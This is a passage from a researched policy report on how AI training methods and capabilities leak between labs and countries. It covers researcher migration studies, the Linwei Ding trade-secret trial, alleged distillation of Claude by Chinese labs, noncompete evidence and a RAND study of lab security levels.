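Shlegeris expects the information gap to shrink in the short term, because competition pushes labs to release models soon after finishing them. It could grow again if one lab's AI systems speed up its research so much that it no longer feels pressure to release. Faster research would also mean that a gap of the same length covers more progress. If research moves twice as fast, as METR estimates it now does at Anthropic, an outsider who is 2.5 months behind misses as much as someone five months behind would have missed before.

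### Chinese researchers in the United States

American policymakers worry more about researchers moving to China than about moves between San Francisco companies. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often this happens. It follows up on an older study by the Paulson Institute, which randomly sampled 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019 and looked up their 675 authors. Of these, 100 had an undergraduate degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution.

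Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample this size, the true share who had moved to Chinese institutions could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. Even the upper figure is lower than the 20–33% of recent hires that frontier labs lost within two years. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because 40 of the 87 who stayed are now professors, who change jobs less often than engineers. But a method known inside an American lab seems much more likely to reach another American lab through hiring than to go directly to a Chinese one.

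The study classified employers by the location of their headquarters. Someone who moved from Microsoft's offices near Seattle to its Beijing laboratory would still count as working at an American institution, so the study may miss some people who returned to China.

Head counts also don't show how much influence some researchers have. Of the ten who joined Chinese institutions, two founded startups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. His career is the clearest case of an American-trained researcher building a leading Chinese lab. It is hard to say which methods he brought with him, because he had published his American research and Moonshot's competitors could read it too.

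The Paulson Institute repeated its study with authors from NeurIPS 2022. The 38% in the table comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and the other figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang.

| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a first degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| At American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
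| With a first degree from China, among those at American institutions | 27% | 38% |

Multiplying the last row by the second shows that Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions made up about 16% of all authors in both years, so the last row doesn't mean that the United States was attracting a growing share of Chinese talent. The total share of authors educated in China rose to nearly half, so the proportion of them working at American institutions fell from 56% to about a third. America didn't lose many of the researchers it already had, but most of the growth took place in China.

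American visa policy may be part of the reason. From 2018 the US government imposed or proposed restrictions on student visas, and Chinese students faced long delays renewing theirs. Chinese engineers described customs officers confiscating and searching electronic devices. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt the government had racially profiled them. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) also cites the Trump administration's more recent immigration crackdown and growing anti-China feeling in Silicon Valley.

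Most researchers who had already settled in the United States stayed despite this. Restrictions may have had more effect on people deciding whether to come, but Chinese universities and companies were also improving and beginning to offer frontier work at home, which would also have influenced those people. No study separates the two effects. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, warns that visa restrictions on Chinese students could backfire by speeding up China's own training of AI researchers. Refusing a visa stops someone from learning at an American lab, but it also leaves a capable researcher available for Chinese labs to hire.

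### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek is a test of how much a Chinese lab depends on people with American experience. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. They found affiliations for 201, of whom 111 (55%) had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

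In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering 356 authors and seven papers. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had purely Chinese careers, a share almost unchanged from before. Eighty authors had an American affiliation. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The update concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave.

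That 70.3% is compatible with the finding that 87 of 100 researchers stayed, because the studies start from different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang took people working in the American system and tracked where they went. Zegart and Johnston took people who had written papers for a company in China, which excluded nearly everyone who had trained in America and stayed. A survey of DeepSeek's staff can therefore show how many of them once studied in the United States, but not what share of America's Chinese students go home.

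The affiliations are also doubtful. Many Chinese researchers share a name, and OpenAlex sometimes merges their records. According to the 2025 study, past or present employers of DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital in Boston, a fuel-cell manufacturer and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States. Liang took both his degrees at Zhejiang University, and his record probably includes work by someone else with the same name. In *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026), an OpenAlex user reports a similar case in which the catalogue apparently confused an author with a biomedical researcher.

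The two Hoover studies also give different figures for DeepSeek's core team. The first identified 31 people who had worked on all five papers. Of the 28 with usable records, 14 had purely Chinese careers. The update also counts 31 people on all seven papers, presumably the same ones, but lists only ten with purely Chinese careers. Four of DeepSeek's main researchers are unlikely to have taken foreign posts in a little over a year while still writing its papers, so changes to the catalogue are a more likely explanation.

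These errors mostly overstate American experience. Merging the records of a DeepSeek engineer and a doctor in Boston gives the engineer a false American career and probably many extra citations. The true share of authors with purely Chinese careers is therefore probably above 55%, and the high citation counts of the "American-trained" group are suspect. Authorship is also only a rough guide to who developed the methods, since about a quarter of the people credited on the V3 paper worked in data annotation, business or compliance.

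If anything, correcting the data would strengthen the main finding that DeepSeek built a leading lab mostly with people trained in China. Those people could still read American papers and query American models, but a rule that kept Chinese researchers out of American labs would not have affected most of them.

### Noncompete agreements and the cost of slowing people down

Companies can also try to keep their knowledge with noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for a set period after leaving. Most American states enforce these agreements if a court finds them reasonable, but California doesn't, so an engineer there can leave OpenAI and join Anthropic immediately. California's ban doesn't protect DeepMind's staff in London, and Fortune reports that Anthropic's rivals have used strict noncompetes to retain researchers.

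A year's delay would make many insights outdated. By the earlier formula, other labs catch up with a twofold reduction in compute in about five to eight months, so an engineer who knew how to achieve one when they left would have little advantage to offer by the end of the year. They would still have their general skill, though some of that would also be out of date.

*AI Spillover is Different* cites earlier research finding that California's ban substantially increased job moves in information technology and helped Silicon Valley to form. But California also has Stanford, Berkeley and a large venture capital industry, so comparing it with other states doesn't isolate the effect of the ban. Economists get better evidence by following states that changed their laws.

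*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) found that making noncompetes easier to enforce led firms to spend more on research, as supporters of noncompetes would expect, but to produce fewer patents. Inventors changed jobs less often, fewer people started businesses, and supplementary evidence suggested that knowledge spread less. An earlier version of the paper, *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used every change in state noncompete law from 1991 to 2014 and estimated that an average-sized increase in enforceability reduced a state's patents, weighted by citations, by 16–19%.

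Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also found that stricter enforcement of noncompete agreements reduced innovation, with the largest effect on the most novel patents. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforcement lowered workers' pay and made them less likely to change jobs, and that some of the harm spread to neighbouring states.

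These studies are good evidence that job moves spread useful knowledge, but they cover industries that patent their inventions. AI labs keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them, so the effect there may be much larger or smaller.

*AI Spillover is Different* looks at AI workers directly, using about 460 million job records and the accounts of 3,502 listed American companies from 2010 to 2023. For each company, the researchers calculated an "AI pool":

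AI pool = sum over source firms of (AI share of the source firm's staff × source firm's share of the recruits)

If a company hires half its AI recruits from a firm where 10% of staff do AI work and half from one where 2% do, its pool is 6%, the average of the two. Companies with larger pools had higher sales for a given amount of labour, capital and materials. The researchers estimated the contribution to productivity at about 0.5%. Earlier studies found 2–3% for information technology workers, but those workers made up a share of the workforce ten times as large.

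A successful company may find it easier to recruit from AI-intensive firms. To account for this, the researchers used differences in noncompete enforcement between the states that recruits came from, which affect hiring but should have little direct effect on the recruiting company's sales. The result was in the same direction. But the pool would be 6% regardless of what the recruits knew, so a positive effect could reflect secret methods, general skill or better contacts.

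The study's other main finding, that recruits from "flat" organisations with few layers of management are worth more, is less convincing. The researchers measured flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of management levels. A company with 100,000 employees and ten levels scores 10,000, and a startup with 50 employees and five levels scores ten. The measure may mainly pick out large companies, so the finding may only show that recruits from large companies are worth more.

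A government that wanted to slow the spread of training methods could allow longer noncompetes for a few hundred people with the most sensitive knowledge. The state-level studies suggest that this would slow the spread somewhat, but would also reduce innovation and pay. It would do less to stop moves abroad, because an American court can't easily enforce an agreement against someone who lives and works in Beijing.

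## Court records and government accusations of theft

An engineer who changes jobs can lawfully take general skills to a new employer, but stealing confidential files can be a crime. Criminal trials give the best public evidence of such theft, because prosecutors must prove their account beyond reasonable doubt and defence lawyers can challenge it. Civil suits require a lower standard of proof, and government agencies can publish warnings without proving anything in public. The best-documented case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer.

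### What Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics chips (GPUs) run machine learning efficiently. From May 2022 to the spring of 2023 he copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to prosecution figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. A few weeks after he began copying, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to make software for coordinating large clusters of AI chips.

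Prosecutors claimed 105 of the documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) divides the secrets into seven categories covering three kinds of equipment, including TPUs (AI chips that Google designs itself) and SmartNICs (network cards that move data quickly between machines).

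| Equipment | Hardware secrets | Software secrets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPUs | Specifications of the chip's main components; design and performance of chips, machines and whole systems | Managing each chip and dividing work among many |
| GPUs | Design and performance of machines and whole systems | Dividing work among many chips |
| SmartNIC | A custom chip component | High-speed networking |

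The documents in the seven categories explained how to build and run the computers that train Google's models. They did not cover training methods, such as how to choose the training text, design the network or decide which answers to reward. The software designs come closest to an algorithmic insight, since a program that keeps thousands of chips busy makes training cheaper. But much of the TPU software would be of little direct use to a company without TPUs.

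The indictment describes the other 1,150 or so documents only as confidential information. Ding's job gave him access to material about the models that ran on Google's machines, so some of those documents might have been about training. Prosecutors did not charge him with stealing any secret about training.

Ding sent colleagues at Zhisuan a document saying that they knew Google's computing platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could do this. Prosecutors argued that the files would let him skip large parts of the design work that had taken Google a decade.

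Google took about 19 months to discover most of the copying. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed some newer transfers and questioned Ding, who signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Google searched his earlier network activity only after learning, later that month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

### How half the convictions fell

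In January 2026 a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secrets. For theft, prosecutors had to show that Ding meant to benefit someone other than Google, which could be himself. For espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier held, in a ruling quoted by Courthouse News, that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft.

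Ding mainly argued that the documents weren't legally secret. His lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, and that the company labelled confidential material inconsistently. Prosecutors replied that Google logged transfers, trained its staff and restricted the most sensitive files to people who needed them for work. The jury sided with the prosecutors. In June Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

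The espionage counts failed because prosecutors had based the theft charges on copying that ended in April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. For example, he had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China match the rest of the world in computing infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Justice also said in its January press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, that he had intended to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips.

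Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

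On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. They cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going (MLex, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*). The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the secrets to anyone.

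The trial established that Ding took the files, but it produced no evidence that another company learned anything from them. The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing what remains of his conviction.

### Sanctions on Ding's backers

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups. A MiraclePlus affiliate had agreed to provide Zhisuan with capital in return for a 7% stake. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities, which include two venture funds, or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

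The department found, without a trial, that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft on or after 5 January 2023. The finding is compatible with Chhabria's view that Ding never built anything, because a company can take part in a theft through its founder without getting a product from it. The penalties for MiraclePlus may have more effect than those for Zhisuan, since they give other investors a reason to ask where a founder's designs came from.

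China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry also said that China's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. The court record partly supports this claim in Ding's case, since Ding's files produced no known AI achievement.

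### Lawsuits over departing employees

A company can sue a former employee under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act without waiting for a prosecutor, and it has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. It must identify the secret and show that it took reasonable steps to protect it and that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. The act allows a rival to work out the method independently or by studying a product it lawfully bought.

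*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes the usual accusations from a law firm's point of view. An employee allegedly takes secrets about a model during their last days at a job, hides the copying and goes straight to a competitor. The paper advises hiring companies to get written assurances that recruits aren't bringing a former employer's files.

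In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, for allegedly copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it was hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets.

In February 2026, federal judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. The complaint made detailed allegations about what departing employees had taken, but it lacked facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged them to take the material or had used it after they arrived. Lin was judging whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a case against OpenAI, so she didn't decide whether the employees had stolen anything.

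A suit against the new employer is harder to win because that company holds any evidence that it used the secrets. California courts also reject the argument that a recruit will inevitably disclose secrets in a similar job, so a lab there can't block a move just because the risk is obvious. The old employer can find records of an employee copying files, but not of one remembering a useful training setting.

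An older dispute reached trial. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving car affiliate, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of taking about 14,000 files before he joined Uber. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft. The dispute was mainly about laser sensors, so here too the secrets were largely hardware. Because the companies settled, no jury decided whether Uber had used them.

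### Warnings from governments

Government accusations cover far more activity than the court cases, but with much less public evidence. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of taking American AI capabilities. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) reports that the agencies named several companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The agencies also described a grey market of intermediaries that gives Chinese firms access to American models despite geographic restrictions.

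The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called them unfounded and said that China's progress reflected its own strength in science and technology. In the remarks CNN quotes, neither the embassy nor Mao addresses the alleged traffic.

The agencies also argued that the scale of the campaigns showed distillation to be the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Scale alone does not establish this, because the number of queries does not measure how much the answers improved a company's model. Measuring that would require training the model with and without the answers.

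At the June 2026 hearing of the House Select Committee on China, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, made a much broader charge. According to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026), he described a Chinese campaign to obtain Western technology through hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment, and credited it with much of China's economic and military rise. John Yang, the head of a civil rights group, rejected the case for broad measures against people of Chinese descent and asked the committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". China's commerce ministry answered charges of this kind in its October statement, which attributed the country's AI progress to basic research and investment.

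Britain gave a more specific warning about a different activity, the funding of academic research. On 30 September the security service MI5 said that more than 100 academics in the UK had contributed to projects funded by the China General Technology Research Institute. According to ChinaTechNews' *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), MI5 believes the institute exists mainly to fund research that improves the espionage techniques of China's civilian intelligence service. The topics included AI and ways of hiding messages. China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

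MI5 did not accuse the academics of stealing from AI companies, and said that many had taken part in good faith. The institute had allegedly paid for their knowledge through ordinary research funding. If MI5 is right, the episode is evidence that a Chinese agency acquired AI expertise, but it shows little about how training methods leave frontier labs.

The evidence is thinnest in The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), a November article about warnings from US intelligence. It names no official American document and includes no Chinese reply. Much of it repeats older material, including Ding's arrest, MI5's alert and Anthropic's complaint about distillation, so treating such articles as separate evidence risks counting the same few cases several times. The article omits both Ding's conviction and his acquittal on the espionage counts. It also cites a European agency's estimate that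 China's security and intelligence services deploy about 600,000 people, which indicates how much spying China could do but not what its spies have obtained.

### Why so much of the alleged theft is distillation

Anyone who can use a model can collect its answers, so distillation does not require a spy or a stolen file. A company that sells access to its model can count the requests it suspects. Distillation is therefore easy to do on a large scale and easier for the victim to notice than a leaked idea, which helps explain why it dominates the recent accusations.

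The process has three steps:

1. The follower sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of questions and tasks.
2. It saves the answers and, where it can check them, discards the bad ones.
3. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers.

In the third step, the training program lowers this quantity for each token w of the teacher's answer:

loss = −log S(w)

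S(w) is the probability the student assigns to w, given the question and the answer so far. The loss is 2.3 if the student assigns the teacher's token a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it assigns 90%. Over millions of examples, the student learns to answer as the teacher would.

A company that distils its own model can do better, because it can see the probability T(w) that the teacher gave to every possible token. It then minimises:

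loss = −Σ T(w) × log S(w)

Suppose the teacher model gives "rises" a 60% chance of being the next word, "grows" 30% and "falls" 10%. The model's owner can train the student on all three probabilities from a single example, but a customer who gets only text sees one word. Distillation originally meant training on the full probabilities, which is why Epoch AI calls the term inaccurate for training on a rival's text.

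In either version, the student model learns what a good answer looks like. The answers don't reveal the reward used to train the teacher, the settings that kept its training stable or the experiments that failed.

Having the method matters more over time, because a lab can reuse it for every later model. A lab that relies on distillation needs access to the teacher model again for each new advance, and the model's owner can refuse. But access to a capable model can also help a lab learn methods, because the model can explain research ideas and write training code, and some of its answers may contain hints about how its developer works.

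Distillation is also hard to classify under trade secret law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation doesn't. Using a false identity to get access can count as improper means under the federal act, though reverse engineering by itself does not. Whether a model's answer is a secret is less clear when the company would sell the same answer to other customers.

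### Anthropic's accusation

Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three companies.

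Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long, it would have collected a little over a billion tokens, about a quarter of what Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. That could still help with particular skills, such as using software tools, but it would contribute little to a model that DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

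Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its count of exchanges is somewhat credible. Linking an account to a particular Chinese lab requires more inference, and outsiders can't check the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has campaigned for tighter controls on the chips they buy. It could strengthen its case by letting an independent investigator examine the accounts, as it lets METR examine its research.

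### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving in compute rests on three pieces of evidence that don't measure quite the same thing.

On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, an ordinary model would need several times as much pretraining compute to match the scores of models distilled from R1. On MATH, it would need several orders of magnitude more. This large difference suggests that neither result reflects the distilled models' overall ability.

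The second is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. The third is OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

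Small student models also lose some abilities faster than others. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 83.9% on MATH, compared with 97.3% for R1. On GPQA it scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1, and guessing would give about 25%. A developer that reported only the MATH score would make the copy look much closer to the original than it was.

A several-fold saving is large compared with what most individual training methods save. A fourfold saving, by the earlier formula, equals about 15 months of progress if methods improve threefold a year, or nine months if they improve sixfold. Unlike using a stolen method, distillation can't begin until someone else has a stronger model and lets others use it. A lab that kept its best model for internal use would prevent rivals from distilling it.

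Distillation also does not remove a lab's need for its own training methods. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch AI cites, thinks 100 billion tokens from Claude could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he points out that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. The accused companies would still have to build a system for that training, which casts further doubt on the agencies' description of distillation as the core of the companies' work.

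Keeping training methods secret would not prevent distillation, the most widely alleged form of copying. To limit distillation, a nonproliferation regime would have to control who can use the strongest models, and how much.

### Which thefts come to light

Google searched Ding's old records after he promoted his own company onstage in Beijing while still employed by Google. A more careful thief might have escaped notice. The case also involved thousands of pages, which are easier to trace than the few lines of code that Dario Amodei described as worth $100 million. Prosecutions therefore probably overrepresent careless people and bulky engineering documents, and underrepresent the compact training methods that would be easiest to pass on.

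Court records also depend on which cases prosecutors pursue. In April 2025 Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought Ding's case if it had involved a country other than China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If investigators pay more attention to Chinese companies, a list of prosecutions can't show whether those companies steal more than others. The record also depends on whether victims report thefts, since a company that does may have to discuss its secrets and security failures in court.

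The most successful spies may not appear in any record for years. Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union during the 1940s and was arrested only in 1950. Google's threat intelligence team reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting proprietary models and source code. Google sells security services, so it benefits from such warnings, but it also sees many attacks that others don't. Outsiders can't tell whether intelligence agencies have good evidence that they can't publish without exposing a source, or have little evidence and an interest in warning of a threat. A denial from Beijing doesn't help, because it would deny a real operation too.

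To prove that a stolen method produced a rival frontier model, an accuser would have to trace the method to the rival and show that the model would have been much worse without it. The Ding trial established the theft of hardware and software designs but not their use. The dismissed version of xAI's complaint against OpenAI did not adequately allege use. Anthropic's accusation, even if every figure in it is correct, concerns Claude's answers, not how Anthropic trained it. A civil suit could supply the missing evidence, but companies often settle before a trial makes their code and training records public.

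## Expert judgements on keeping methods secret inside a lab

Court records contain little about how a lab could keep a method secret when it takes only a few lines to write down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND put that problem to a panel of specialists at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and published their study in July 2026. It describes what a lab would probably have to do to protect a given insight from a given kind of attacker, and leaves each lab to decide which insights are worth protecting.

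### Twenty experts and a yes-or-no vote

Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by completing worksheets separately. Before the workshop they rated how feasible various attacks were and how well various defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

The resulting catalogue lists 44 ways a lab could lose an insight, in nine categories that include stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, physical access and human contact. RAND had already listed 38 of them in a 2024 study of model weight security. Five of the six additions involve someone seeing, hearing or remembering an idea, which wouldn't work for model weights because a person can't memorize a trillion numbers.

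Each expert gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers pooled and converted to a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the experts' opinions of the attackers with the experts' opinions of the defences, and adjusted the recommended defences where there was a gap.

The study doesn't give its conversion formula, but a simple one would be 1 plus four times the share of experts who call an attack feasible. If 12 of 20 do, the score is 3.4. Such a score measures agreement among the experts rather than the attack's chance of success, so an attack that everyone considers possible scores 5 whether it would work half the time or once in a thousand attempts. Even if the panel were a random sample of security experts, which it wasn't, the true score in this example could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores,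 but that appendix covers a different topic and doesn't include them.

The panel included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people). The study lists only one expert in AI research. The group was therefore better placed to judge how a thief would get in than how much a security rule would slow research.

### Five attackers and five levels of protection

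The study takes its five classes of attacker from the earlier work on weights and matches each to a security level. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 4 also follows the rules of levels 1 to 3.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Changes to a researcher's day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Stronger logins and monitored laptops |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Security training, no sensitive work on personal messaging apps, other teams' results only when needed |
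| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Company devices only, no USB drives, clear desks, codenamed projects, software that flags unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | No outside devices or Wi-Fi in secure areas, searches on leaving, travel approval, disclosure of risky relationships |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No remote work on insights, security clearance, one project at a time, possibly housing on site |

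Insiders are in the third class despite having much less money than a crime syndicate, because they start with access. The study's claims are more tentative for the top level. A level 1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

Level 4 may be too weak to protect the best insights. If some secrets are worth $100 million, as Dario Amodei said, a government willing to spend a fifth of that on stealing one would have twice the budget that level 4 is meant to withstand.

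### One question at each level

The study follows a request through an imaginary company. One team has a recipe for training models with much less compute. Dr Chen, on another team, is deciding which training data to prioritise and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs the conversation, but she can still read all of the other team's files.

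At level 2, an employee who needs information from another team asks her manager, who asks the head of that team, who sends a summary of only the part she needs. This is a simple form of compartmentalization, which means dividing the company's knowledge so that a thief who gets into one part doesn't get the rest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle of protecting insights, and their experts strongly agreed.

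At level 3, the two projects have codenames and lists of authorised people. A researcher cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between these projects before. At level 4, two people must approve the request. Chen's copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked, and her computer tracks every document she makes from it.

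At level 5, answering one question from Chen takes the time of at least four other people. She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the answer in a separate building, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her on a storage device under a two-person rule.

In the earlier estimate of staff turnover, the chance that at least one person who knows a method leaves for a competitor falls from 94% to 51% if five people know it instead of twenty.

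The drawback is harder to see, because Chen gets an answer only to the question she asked. If she would have spotted a mistake in the recipe, or recognised that it solved a different problem on her own team, nobody finds out. The study calls the level 5 rule against working in more than one top compartment particularly challenging, because AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

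AI systems make it harder to compartmentalize research within a lab. An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee material from a project they aren't cleared for. To keep projects separate, a lab would have to restrict its AI agents' access as well as its staff's, which would make the agents less useful for research.

### What worried the experts

Workshop participants consistently ranked human contact as the top threat. This includes bribery, planted employees, and staff who reveal too much in a conference talk or over drinks. Most participants worked on computer security and had reason to favour technical threats, which makes this finding more credible.

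The experts also judged that attackers of every class, including amateurs, could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed because the defender made a mistake, so expensive defences against foreign agencies do little good at a lab that hasn't fixed such mistakes.

The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, which resemble ordinary good practice, but disagreed about measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Some people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most people from intelligence thought them essential for defending against a state. Neither group has published evidence that would settle the disagreement, and both may be generalising from the attackers they know.

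Levels 4 and 5 call for secure buildings and vetting programmes that can take years to set up, and the study expects labs to need government help with some of this. Level 5 would also restrict certain insights to people cleared by a single country, excluding foreign nationals. In a 2022 sample of NeurIPS authors at American institutions, 38% had a first degree from China. Some will have become US citizens, but the rule could still exclude a large share of the people best able to use the insights it protects.

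### Why the best ideas are hard to hold

The properties that make an insight valuable also tend to make it hard to keep secret. A method that improves every model is useful to every team, so more people need to know it, and a simple idea is easier to build on and to repeat to others.

Defences designed for model weights don't carry over to training methods, because a method takes up far less data. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on lab security, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so under a hypothetical limit of 63 kilobytes a second, stealing it would take about a year. A 500-byte description of a training trick would leave in less than a hundredth of a second under the same limit, and an employee could memorise it anyway.

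### Aschenbrenner's call for a lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for protecting methods in June 2024, before the RAND study. He wrote that American labs were protecting their most important secrets no better than an ordinary start-up would. He thought labs needed to secure their methods years before their weights, because they were already inventing the techniques that would produce human-level AI. He predicted that without better security, they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

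Aschenbrenner estimated that good secrecy could be worth as much to the United States as having 10 to 100 times the compute. He assumed that methods improve about 3.2-fold a year, which implies a lead of two to four years. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI announced it, and at that rate the lead was equivalent to only about 1.5 times the compute. Counting from November 2023, when OpenAI already had an early form of its reasoning work, the lead was 14 months, equivalent to about 3.8 times the compute, which is substantial but well short of tenfold.

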